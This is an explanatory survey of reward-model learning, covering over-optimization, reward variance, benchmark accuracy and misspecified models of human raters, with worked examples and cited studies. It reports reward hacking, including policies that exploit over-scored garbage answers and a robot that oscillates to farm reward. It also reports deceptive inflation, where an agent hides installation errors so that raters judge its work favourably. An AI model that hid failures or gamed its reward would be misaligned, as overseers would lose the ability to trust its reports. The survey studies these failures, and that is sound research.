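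A low average error thus gives a guarantee for small n, but the guarantee soon becomes useless as n grows. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is garbage, worth 0, but the reward model scores it at 10. The other answers have intended rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model scores them exactly. The average error is 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001. If we compare two random answers, the model can only be wrong if one of them is garbage, which happens about 0.02% of the time, so its accuracy on pairs is at least 99.98%.

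| Answers drawn (n) | Chance of drawing an over-scored answer | Average error of the answer kept | Bound on that error | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.95 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 6.3 | 10 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 10 | 100 | below 0.001 |

The chance in the second column is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. Searching helps at first because the model is right about nearly all answers. Past a few hundred draws, garbage turns up often enough to cancel the gains, and with 10,000 draws the result is worse than taking the first answer. The average learned score of the answer kept rises throughout.

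Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem. A test set of 1,000 random pairs has an 82% chance of containing no over-scored answer, and the model would then rank every pair correctly.

### How far a given number of comparisons can take a policy

Researchers call this pattern *over-optimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the classic measurements of it in 2023. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters so that they could measure the intended reward directly. As they optimized a policy against a second reward model, fitted to the gold model's choices, the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, and later fell. They also varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law for its effect.

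Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their mathematical model, the intended rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers relevant. Raters make M comparisons following Bradley–Terry exactly, and the policy may diverge from the starting policy by at most K. The gain in average intended reward is then at most

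σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

whatever method the developers use. The term in M has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows.

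If every answer is relevant and σ = 1, the gain can be at most 3.8 with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. A divergence of 8, about what best-of-8,192 sampling produces, limits the gain to at most 4. The amount of data is therefore a tighter limit than the divergence with 600 comparisons, but not with 300,000.

The formula caps the gain but doesn't imply that intended reward eventually falls. The proof describes a scoring rule that prevents a fall, in which each answer's score is its expected reward given all the comparisons. The average intended reward of any policy chosen on the basis of those comparisons then equals its average score, so raising one raises the other. Under this rule, an answer with a single lucky win scores only a little above average. Plain maximum likelihood doesn't prevent a fall. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a policy trained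 on the maximum-likelihood reward can fail even if Bradley–Terry is correct.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law on language models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the gold standard and judged pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers fitted smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, to between 600 and 300,000 of these judgements. For each, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling achieved on new prompts for any n up to 8,192. For the smallest model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the judgements contained Bradley–Terry noise. For the two larger models, with noiseless judgements, √(log M) fitted better than log M by a small but statistically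 significant margin. The experiments show strongly diminishing returns to data and give some support to the predicted √(log M) curve over the log M curve.

The theorem isolates the effect of limited data because everything in it is well specified. The experiments do not separate that effect from misspecification. A network with 0.6 billion parameters may be unable to represent the judgements of one with 70 billion, however much data it gets. In the noiseless runs, the better answer always won, which Bradley–Terry can only approximate. The study by Gao and colleagues also mixes these causes, since it used noiseless labels and reward models of various sizes.

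A score can also rise without any improvement in true reward simply because the objective was wrong from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a reward deliberately built from surface features of the text. Over about 15,000 scored answers, that reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. No amount of data would have corrected this objective, even though the graph looks like over-optimization of a learned reward.

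### Reward models that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere

Two reward models can fit the same comparisons equally well and still differ about answers that the comparisons do not cover. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper by Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, found this in practice. Reward models that performed similarly on data like their training data gave very different scores to the outputs of policies optimized against them. The policies also differed, and the random seed used to pretrain the reward model, before it was trained on any human comparisons, strongly influenced them. Best-of-n sampling made the problem worse by favouring the outputs on which the reward models disagreed most.

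In the example with garbage answers, suppose two reward models each give far too high a score to a different 1 in 10,000 answers. They agree on at least 99.96% of pairs, but when each is used to pick the best of 10,000 draws, it usually picks garbage that the other would score at 0. Developers can combine the models by taking the lower of the two scores, which is 0 for each garbage answer. Averaging the scores doesn't help, because the average is still 5, which beats every good answer. Eisenstein and colleagues report that a simple way of combining several models reduces the problem, though the title of their longer paper says that such ensembles "do not eliminate reward hacking". No way of combining the models removes an error that they all share.

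Comparing reward models that differ only in their random seed comes close to isolating the effect of incomplete data. They share the same formula and training comparisons, so any flaw in the formula affects all of them, and their disagreement must come from what the data didn't determine. But disagreement about an output shows only that at least one model is wrong about it. It doesn't show how much intended reward the resulting policy loses, and misspecification may have contributed to that loss.

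### Accurate rewards that train slowly

A reward that ranks every answer correctly may still work poorly for training. Developers usually train language models with *policy-gradient* methods, which sample answers from the current policy and make those that score above average more likely. If all the likely answers score about the same, each training step changes the policy very little.

Suppose a policy gives answer P with probability p and answer Q otherwise, where p is the logistic function of a single adjustable number, and the learned reward scores P higher than Q by Δ. The average learned reward then changes with that number at the rate p(1 − p)Δ. Continuous gradient ascent from p = 0.5 takes 13.3/Δ time units to reach p = 0.9. That is about 66 units for a gap of 0.2 and about 66,000 for a gap of 0.0002, although both rewards rank the two answers correctly. With the usual penalty on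 drift, at λ = 0.1, training on the second reward would never reach p = 0.9, because the ideal policy gives P only 50.05% of the time.

Multiplying the whole reward by 1,000 would solve the problem for one prompt. But if the gaps are tiny on some prompts and large on others, a scale that suits the first group will be far too large for the second.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Let V be the variance of the learned reward under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise either the expected learned reward or the expected intended reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3). This is because, for language models, a low variance implies a small slope, and the slope cannot grow quickly because the higher derivatives are small too.

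A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still have arbitrarily low variance. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward that makes improvement arbitrarily slow. There is also a reward that ranks almost every pair wrongly but leads to fast improvement. It gives 1 to a single good answer and scores close to 0 to all the others, in the wrong order. Training quickly makes the good answer more likely, provided that the starting policy already gives it often enough. The best reward therefore depends on the policy. A reward that singles out one good answer is of little use for a policy that almost never gives that answer, while a reward that singles out another may work well. These last results assume exact gradients and a separate parameter for every answer, which real language models do not have. The bound on improvement time applies to language models in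 general, but it also assumes exact gradients.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as the ground truth, which let them measure the intended reward. They trained five reward models on its judgements, varying how many of the training prompts had answers from the policy itself rather than from the UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth reward was the ground truth with its scores shrunk to a thousandth on half of the prompts, which preserves the ranking of answers to each prompt but greatly reduces the variance on that half. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on each one, and another on the ground truth itself.

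| Reward used in training | Variance under starting policy | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, policy's answers for all prompts | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned, policy's answers for half the prompts | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Learned, no answers from the policy | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Ground truth | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

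Training on the shrunken reward raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards did. For roughly the first pass through the prompts, training on a learned reward even raised the ground-truth reward faster than training on the ground truth itself. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner, and the ground-truth reward sometimes fell.

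After half a pass, the gain in ground-truth reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six rewards, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow, so the negative signs do not mean that accuracy is harmful in general. In three repetitions with a smaller language model, the correlation between variance and the gain was weaker, between 0.26 and 0.41.

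Comparing the ground truth with its shrunken copy isolates the effect of optimization, since neither is wrong about which answer is better. But a correctly specified Bradley–Terry model with unlimited data would recover the size of each gap as well as its direction, so it would not produce the shrunken copy. The run on the ground truth itself is therefore better evidence that a well-specified model can be slow to train on, though the disadvantage there was temporary. The results for the five learned rewards combine the effects of slow optimization and poor coverage, and perhaps misspecification.

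High variance doesn't make up for low accuracy. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models on four publicly available reward models. The reward model with the lowest score on a standard test, 65 out of 100, had the highest variance for every starting policy. Training on it produced the largest rise in its own scores, but not the largest rise in the ground truth. The reward model that raised the ground truth most varied with the starting policy, as the theory predicts.

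### Accuracy and the trained policy

Best-of-n sampling involves no gradual training, so slow optimization cannot affect it, and a perfectly accurate reward always picks the best of the n draws. Accuracy should therefore predict the results of best-of-n sampling better than those of reinforcement learning, and *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that it does. On this benchmark, reward models must usually pick the one good answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, scores correlated at 0.87 with performance on seven sets of tasks when each model picked the best of 16 answers. With so few draws, an error that affects one answer in 10,000 would hardly ever matter.

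The same researchers used PPO, a common policy-gradient method, to train policies on 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 across nine sets of tasks, and direct preference optimization on the same kind of data raised this to 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from about 50 to 69 all raised the policy to roughly the same level, so greater accuracy made little difference above a modest threshold. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model was built from a different language model than the policy or trained on different prompts. In those cases, even the reward models with the highest benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy at all.

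The drop with different prompts suggests a lack of coverage, but the experiments cannot rule out misspecification. They measured success by test scores, and nobody knows whether the class of reward functions fitted to people's preferences includes one that produces good test scores.

How well a reward model's accuracy predicts the behaviour of the trained policy also depends on the comparisons used to measure accuracy. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies on 17 reward models and tested how well two benchmarks predicted the results. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained policies, whereas accuracy on a benchmark built for the purpose explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its test of fit to individual users predicts the results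 of both best-of-n sampling and PPO better than other benchmarks do. The importance of coverage would explain both findings, but the less predictive benchmarks may instead have measured agreement with a different standard.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict, and whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. They used each to train the same language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model kept improving on outside tests in only one of them. In the other, its performance collapsed.

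The two models differed in how often they were right for a bad reason. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a reward model correctly prefers a kind reply to a cold one, but does so because the kind reply uses bullet points. Lai and colleagues had a stronger language model check the reasons behind correct verdicts. On the three benchmarks, it judged the reasons unsound in 40%, 20% and 37% of cases for the model that trained well, and in 59%, 37% and 62% for the one that trained badly. Across the reward models they tested, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policy's performance, while the share of verdicts that were both correct and soundly reasoned correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

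In the same study, a 14-billion-parameter reward model was trained in two ways. Rewarding it for correct verdicts alone raised its accuracy on the first benchmark from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons also rose, from 40% to 47%. Rewarding it only when the reasons were sound too raised accuracy to 76.3% and lowered that share to 29%. The policy trained on the first version scored 59.4 on average and the policy trained on the second scored 61.7, up from 53.9 at the start.

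A preference for bullet points does no harm as long as the kind reply is also the one with bullet points, just as weights of 0 on correctness and 1 on pleasantness do no harm as long as the correct answer is also the pleasant one. Optimization then finds cold replies with bullet points, which is a failure of identification or coverage. But these reward models are language models that output verdicts, not fitted Bradley–Terry scores, and nobody has shown that any setting of their parameters matches both the raters' choices and the intended reward. Misspecification may therefore also contribute to the collapse.

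## How much an error in the model of the human matters

No model of human choice describes people exactly, so developers need to know which errors change what the trained system does. Some large errors don't change how the learned reward ranks policies, while some tiny ones reverse the ranking.

### Options, information and plans

Steinhardt and Evans show how an observer who misjudges what a person was able to do, what they knew, or what they were working towards can reach a false conclusion about what the person values. If the observer wrongly believes that someone could have taken an action, the person will seem to have had a reason to avoid it. An observer who assumes that everyone knows a café's opening hours will think that someone who walks there after it has closed wanted a walk. If a student reads course notes online every evening to prepare for an exam that no log records, the reading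 will look like an end in itself.

Even deciding what counts as an action requires an assumption. If a video shows a pilot hitting back at an attacker, the blow may express the pilot's values or be a reflex. When software labels the actions in the video, its labels determine which interpretation is used before any inference about rewards begins.

People's attitudes to time cause similar trouble. In Steinhardt and Evans's main example, Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she either relaxes or works, which lowers her utility by 1. If she works, she later receives R, the value she puts on finishing, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. An observer tries to infer R with a model in which Alice does what is best for her, apart from random noise of unknown strength. Without noise, the Alice in this model would either work on the first day or never work at all, so each day of relaxing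 counts as evidence that she doesn't care about finishing. After six days, the observer assigns a very high probability to R being less than 1. An assistant that relied on this estimate might take the paper off her calendar. On the ninth day Alice writes the paper. The observer can now explain her nine days of behavior only as heavy noise, and the estimate of R returns to roughly where it started.

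Steinhardt and Evans compare this with a model that allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of future things falls steeply over the first few days and more slowly after that. Under this model, the probability that Alice doesn't care never becomes high. Suppose that something t days away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full value, that working is worth −1 to Alice, and that finishing is worth 2.5, which she gets the day after she works. Working today is then worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her. Today, she values working tomorrow at −1/2 + 2.5/3 ≈ 0.33, so she waits. The same is true every day until the last, when not working is worth 0, so she works. She therefore puts the paper off for as long as she can, even though finishing it is worth two and a half times the effort to her.

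The second model does better because Steinhardt and Evans included procrastination among its hypotheses. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right that behaviour alone cannot separate rewards from biases, someone has to supply such a hypothesis.

### Options that the person never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines mistakes about which options a person was choosing between. In their example, a shop sells peanuts in an expensive, flashy pack and in a cheaper, dull pack that contains more. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

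More data makes this problem worse. Suppose the robot initially thinks it equally likely that the flashy pack is worth 2 more to the shopper than the dull one, or 2 less. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, buying the flashy pack has a probability of 88% in the first case and 12% in the second. One purchase raises the robot's confidence that the shopper prefers the flashy pack from 50% to 88%, and three purchases raise it to 99.8%. But the purchases contain no information about which pack the shopper prefers, because the shopper saw only the flashy pack and would have bought it either way.

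Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors on grids where a robot must weigh reaching a goal against crossing lava and taking a long time. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from one set, and the robot interpreted the demonstration as a choice from a different set. The researchers measured the loss relative to what the robot would have done had it known the right set. The median loss was zero in each class of error they tested. The average loss was also close to zero when the person's set included the best of all the routes in either set. When only the robot's set included the best route, the average loss was 0.23 if that set also contained all of the person's routes. If it left some of them out, the average was 2.06 and the largest loss was 24.7.

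The largest losses occur when the person's choice is the worst option in the set the robot assumes they chose from. Suppose a person can choose only between two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. If every alternative the robot considers is shorter and has even less lava, the robot infers that the person likes lava and long journeys.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that developers should err on the side of assuming too many options, since a larger set is more likely to contain something worse than what the person chose. This doesn't help in the peanut example, because the robot's mistake there is to assume an option that the shopper never considered.

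### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also choose sensibly among options but be mistaken about what those options are. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only an incomplete record of what a system did, such as a log. The raters form a belief about what happened and compare records by their expected return under that belief, with the usual logistic noise. If developers fit a standard reward model to these comparisons, and the record depends only on what happened, with unlimited data the model learns how good each course of events looks to the raters.

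Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose half of its attempts succeed, which is worth 6, and half fail and damage the system, which is worth −10. Leaving the system alone is worth 0. Raters recognize a success, but an empty log could mean that the assistant did nothing or that it hid a failure. When they see an empty log, they think there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure, so they value the log at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.

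| Policy | True average return | Average return as the raters see it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system alone | 0 | −1 |
| Install and show any errors | −2 | −2 |
| Install and hide any errors | −2 | 2.5 |

A Bradley–Terry model can match these raters' choices exactly, and optimizing the learned reward still produces a policy that installs the software and hides any errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the policy looks better than it is. They also describe *overjustification*, in which a policy gives up true reward to make a good impression. They prove that if the policy that looks best to the raters is not truly optimal, it must show at least one of these faults.

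If developers know what the raters believe, they can sometimes correct for it. In the example, the comparisons show that raters value a visible failure at −10 and an empty log at −1, up to a shared constant. A developer who knows that raters see a 10% chance of a failure behind an empty log can solve −1 = 0.9u + 0.1 × (−10) for u, the value of leaving the system alone, and gets the correct answer of 0. The correction doesn't have to be perfect, since a developer who wrongly put that chance at 20% would get u = 1.25 and still rank leaving the system alone first. But if no failure ever appeared openly in the data, the developer would have one equation with two unknowns, u and the value of a failure. Lang and colleagues show that the remaining ambiguity is sometimes zero and sometimes large enough to allow arbitrarily high regret.

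### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

When people compare short clips of behaviour, developers usually assume that they prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead compare the clips' regret, meaning how much return the actions in each clip gave up compared with the best possible actions. When actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, the regret of a clip is

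V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)],

where V is the highest return still available from a situation. The probability of preferring one clip is then the logistic function of the other clip's regret minus its own.

Suppose a robot loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be indifferent. The regret of the first clip is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the regret of the second is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time. Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences in a grid world and found that the regret model predicted them better. Rewards learned with it also led to policies that matched people's interests better. But the regret model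 also makes a questionable assumption, that people recognize good decisions, which is less plausible where they lack expertise.

A later paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what happens when people judge by regret but developers interpret their choices as judgements of summed reward. In the robot example, the fitted score for each step could be its negated regret, which is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. This score equals the true reward plus potential shaping, so it ranks policies correctly and the developers' mistake does no harm.

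But if all the clips are equally long, adding 1.5 to the score of every step changes none of the predicted choices. A step towards the goal then scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. A robot can gain 1 every two steps by moving back and forth indefinitely, whereas reaching the goal would stop it from adding to its score, so it never goes there. Equal-length clips also leave this constant undetermined when people do judge by summed reward. Knox and colleagues therefore list tasks of variable length among the settings where summed-reward comparisons may fail to identify a suitable reward.

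The two models agree when actions have predictable results and both clips start in the same situation and run to the end of the task. Complete answers to a single prompt meet these conditions, so the difference between the models matters less for ordinary chatbot answers than for robots or for agents whose work people judge in excerpts.

### A definition of robustness

These examples show that some errors are harmless and others disastrous. Skalse and Abate give a general criterion. As before, f is the link from reward to behaviour that the learning algorithm assumes, and g is the true link. They call f *ε-robust* to misspecification with g if four conditions hold for all the rewards under consideration:

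- If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
- If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
- Any behaviour that g can produce, f can also produce.
- f and g are not the same.

The first condition is the important one. If R₂ is the person's true reward, an algorithm that assumes f will learn some R₁ that explains the same behaviour, and the condition requires R₁ to be close to R₂. The second condition excludes models that would fail even if they were correct and succeed only through a lucky combination of errors. Skalse and Abate mostly measure distance with STARC, which is 0 for rewards that order all policies the same way and 1 for rewards that order them in reverse.

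They prove that the Boltzmann-rational model is ε-robust to exactly those people who behave like a Boltzmann-rational person whose reward is at most ε from their own. For example, raters who give the charming answer Q a bonus of 0.5 behave as if P, Q and the garbled string Z were worth 1, 1.3 and 0, when the intended rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0. The distance between these two rewards is 0.20. But robustness requires the distance to be at most ε for every possible reward. If P and Q were the only answers and were nearly equal in value, the same bonus could reverse their order and produce a distance of 1.

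An error in the noise level β does not change the ordering of policies, provided the human is equally noisy in every situation. Suppose two routes are worth 10 and 9 to a driver with β = 3, and an observer assumes β = 1. The observer infers that the routes differ by 3 instead of 1. All the other inferred differences are also three times too large, so the ordering stays the same. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that no other error in the Boltzmann model always preserves the ordering.

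If only the optimal policies have to be right, the Boltzmann model is robust to much more misspecification. The same paper proves that it recovers them, even if it gets the exact action probabilities wrong, as long as the person in each situation takes every action at least occasionally and the best action more often than any other. By contrast, a model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour is not robust to any misspecification.

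### A small error in the discount factor

Observers also have to assume how much people discount the future, and published estimates vary widely. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the distance between the learned reward and the true one cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5. Their theorem covers all the standard behavioural models and any environment in which actions affect what happens next.

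Suppose the designers want to use a discount factor of 0.9, and the observer assumes the person uses it too, but the person is slightly more impatient and uses 0.89. The person can go straight home, which is worth 1, or take a detour, which gives a reward of −890 at the first step and 1,000 at the second. The detour is worth −890 + 0.89 × 1,000 = 0 to the person, who goes straight home 73% of the time with β = 1. The observer concludes that the detour is worth 1 less than going home. With the designers' discount factor, the detour is worth −890 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 10, which is 9 more than going home.

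A second person, who neither pays nor receives anything on the detour, would behave identically, and the observer's conclusion about that person would be correct. At a discount factor of 0.9, the two people's rewards order the policies in opposite ways, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum. Any reward the observer infers from their shared behaviour must therefore be at least 0.5 from one of theirs. If the first person's discount factor were 0.899, a cost of 8,990 and a payment of 10,000 would have the same effect.

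Reward functions at a distance of 0.5 are roughly unrelated, and Skalse and Abate note that almost all pairs are about that far apart. A guarantee that the learned reward is within 0.5 of the true one is therefore little better than choosing a reward at random.

The same limit applies if the observer is wrong about how the person thinks the environment works. The two rewards on the slippery grid lead to the same steering but favour opposite directions on a dry floor, so an observer who assumes the person expects a dry floor can't infer a reward close to both.

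In the detour example, the person would do just as well if the developers skipped the inference and copied the person's most frequent action. More generally, if the inferred reward explains the behaviour exactly and the developers optimize it in the same environment with the same assumed discount factor, the best policy under that reward is always to do what the person does most often. The loss of 9 comes from the person's own impatience, which the inference failed to remove. The danger is greater when developers use the reward in a new environment, where there is no behaviour to copy.

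### Small errors in predicted behaviour

Skalse and Abate prove that a model whose predictions are always nearly right guarantees a nearly right inferred reward if and only if rewards that are far apart always lead to clearly different behaviour. They then show that continuous behavioural models, such as the Boltzmann model, never have this property. A model is continuous if small changes in the reward produce small changes in behaviour.

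People with opposite but very weak preferences behave almost identically. Someone who values P at 0.001 more than Q picks P 50.025% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.975% of the time. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the model of the human can therefore lead to inferring the opposite preference. Considering only large rewards doesn't avoid the problem, because rewards of 100.001 and 100 lead to the same percentages. The differences between rewards would have to be large enough to notice, but also stay below some maximum, since someone who picks P almost every time reveals very little about how they rank Q and a third option, Z.

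This result is less alarming than the one about discounting. If P and Q differ in value by 0.001, confusing them loses only 0.001. STARC treats this as a total loss because it measures losses relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, which is also 0.001 here. In the detour example, by contrast, larger rewards can make the absolute loss arbitrarily large.

### A bound for better-behaved models

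Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a more accurate model of the human leads to a more accurate inferred reward. They describe the reward by a list of parameters and measure its error by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They measure the human model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between real and predicted behaviour.

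Hong and colleagues first consider actions that vary continuously, such as the angle of a steering wheel. They show that for any set of recorded actions, there is a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. They construct this person by raising the probability of the recorded actions, and of a tiny range around each, only when the reward has its true value. The ranges are so narrow that behaviour as a whole hardly changes, but they contain all the data. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist, because the bias has to fall exactly on the actions that somebody happened to record.

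The second result is positive and assumes *strong log-concavity*. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. Roughly speaking, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. If both the real person and the assumed model satisfy this condition, then

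average squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

where the average divergence covers the situations that the person actually encounters. The squared error is thus at most proportional to the model's error. The error itself shrinks more slowly, so making the model a hundred times more accurate reduces the bound on the distance only by a factor of ten.

The condition can fail in ordinary settings. Hong and colleagues give an example on a grid of nine squares, where moving up is the best action if a reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6.

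They also derive bounds for particular biases. If the person and the model differ only in their discount factors, the divergence is at most a constant times the difference between those factors. The constant can be very large. With five actions, rewards of at most 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500, which is too high to be informative.

### Experiments with simulated and real people

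Hong and colleagues tested how reward error depends on model error in three small grid worlds. The goal was worth 3, and a closer, safer stopping point was worth 1. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and headed for the goal too boldly, while others were short-sighted and settled for the stopping point too readily. An observer had to infer the goal's value from their behaviour, assuming that everyone was noisily optimal. As the biases grew, so did the error in the inferred value, but less than proportionally to the divergence in behaviour and without sudden jumps.

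The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated players misjudged the effect of their engines, and others had not finished learning the game.

In the test with real people, ten volunteers played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the volunteers' pooled play and treated it as the true human model. They then tested assumed models that mixed near-optimal play with this imitated play in varying proportions. The more imitated play a model contained, the smaller its error in locating the landing pad.

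This supports the claim that better models give better rewards, but the test was easy. The reward had only one unknown number, and the true value was always among the candidates. The assumed models also improved by moving directly towards the correct one, the imitation of the volunteers, and eventually reached it. In practice, a researcher who improves a model of human behaviour may fix one bias and leave another that used to offset it.

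### Worst cases, typical cases and what to measure

The two groups reach opposite conclusions about inverse reinforcement learning, although their theorems are compatible. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify one set of parameters. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including one in which a detour gives a reward of −890 and then 1,000. If developers consider only rewards for arriving home, they can't represent such a detour, and a small error in the discount factor does less damage. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results. But the restricted set must still contain the true reward, so developers rely on a strong assumption about rewards instead of one about behaviour.

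The groups also disagree about how much worst cases matter. Under Skalse and Abate's definition, a single pair of rewards is enough to rule out robustness. They suggest that the definition could instead require the error to be small with high probability, given a distribution over the rewards people are likely to have. In their earlier paper, they wrote that nearly correct discount factors would presumably lead to similar optimal policies. Their later theorem rules out a general guarantee of this, but it doesn't show that large errors are common.

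Hong and colleagues are right that a bias aimed at the recorded actions is far-fetched, but an error about discounting can mislead a model without that coincidence. Saving, studying and exercising all involve giving something up now for a benefit later, and people often find these choices close. Alice's procrastination is common behaviour, and it misled a standard model for most of the nine days. None of these studies measures how often real biases combine with real choices in this way, so they don't show how reliable the method typically is.

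Skalse and Abate have the better argument about how to measure error, since similar parameters don't ensure a similar ordering of policies. The raters who give Q a bonus of 0.5 for charm are an example. If the difference in reward between Q and P is known to lie between −1 and 1, both the raters and the Bradley–Terry model satisfy log-concavity with c ≈ 0.15. The divergence is 0.031, so the theorem limits the squared error to about 0.42. The inferred difference is 0.3 and the true one is −0.2, so the squared error is 0.25. This is within the bound, but the learned reward wrongly ranks Q above P.

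Hong and colleagues measure error in the reward's parameters, though they acknowledge that better measures exist. They chose parameters partly because people usually infer a reward to use it in a new environment, and some environments can amplify even tiny disagreements between rewards. They argue that one can't bound the loss in performance without knowing the new environment. They also warn that anyone who relies on their bound where log-concavity fails could make catastrophically bad inferences without noticing.

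### When the right order is enough

A chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt involves no discount factor and no dynamics, so developers can't get these wrong. They can still be wrong about the curve that links differences in reward to choices. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that this often doesn't matter, because a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. They call this *order consistency*. For any two answers with different true rewards, it requires

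[r̂(y) − r̂(y′)] × [r(y) − r(y′)] > 0,

where r̂ is the learned reward and r the true one. Any increasing transformation of the true reward satisfies this. With best-of-n sampling, the transformation makes no difference to which answer developers keep.

Sun and colleagues assume that raters pick the better answer at least half the time, and more often when the difference in reward is larger. The curve relating reward difference to the rate of correct choices can be logistic, Gaussian or something else. If raters pick the better answer more than half the time on every pair, a model that always matches the majority's choice gets every pair right. Raters who pick the charming but worse answer 57% of the time violate the assumption, so order consistency does not protect against this kind of systematic bias.

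Sun and colleagues' theorem applies only if the learned ordering agrees with at least 85% of the raters' labels, which requires cleaner labels than they consider typical. In their worked examples, raters label between 67% and 84% of pairs correctly, so even a perfect reward model would not reach 85% agreement.

Getting the compared pairs right also doesn't ensure the right order for other pairs. Suppose four answers have true rewards of 6, 4, 2 and 0, and raters follow Bradley–Terry except that they choose at random 10% of the time. They compare the best answer with the worst, the second with the third, and the third with the worst. The better answer wins 95%, 84% and 84% of these comparisons. A plain Bradley–Terry model can match all three figures exactly:

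| Answer | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 6 | 2.90 |
| Second | 4 | 3.36 |
| Third | 2 | 1.68 |
| Worst | 0 | 0 |

The fitted reward wrongly ranks the second-best answer first. Because some choices are random, every win rate stays below 95%. This makes the one large gap look much smaller than it is, but has less effect on the two small gaps that separate the second-best answer from the worst. Comparing the top two answers directly would reveal the mistake.

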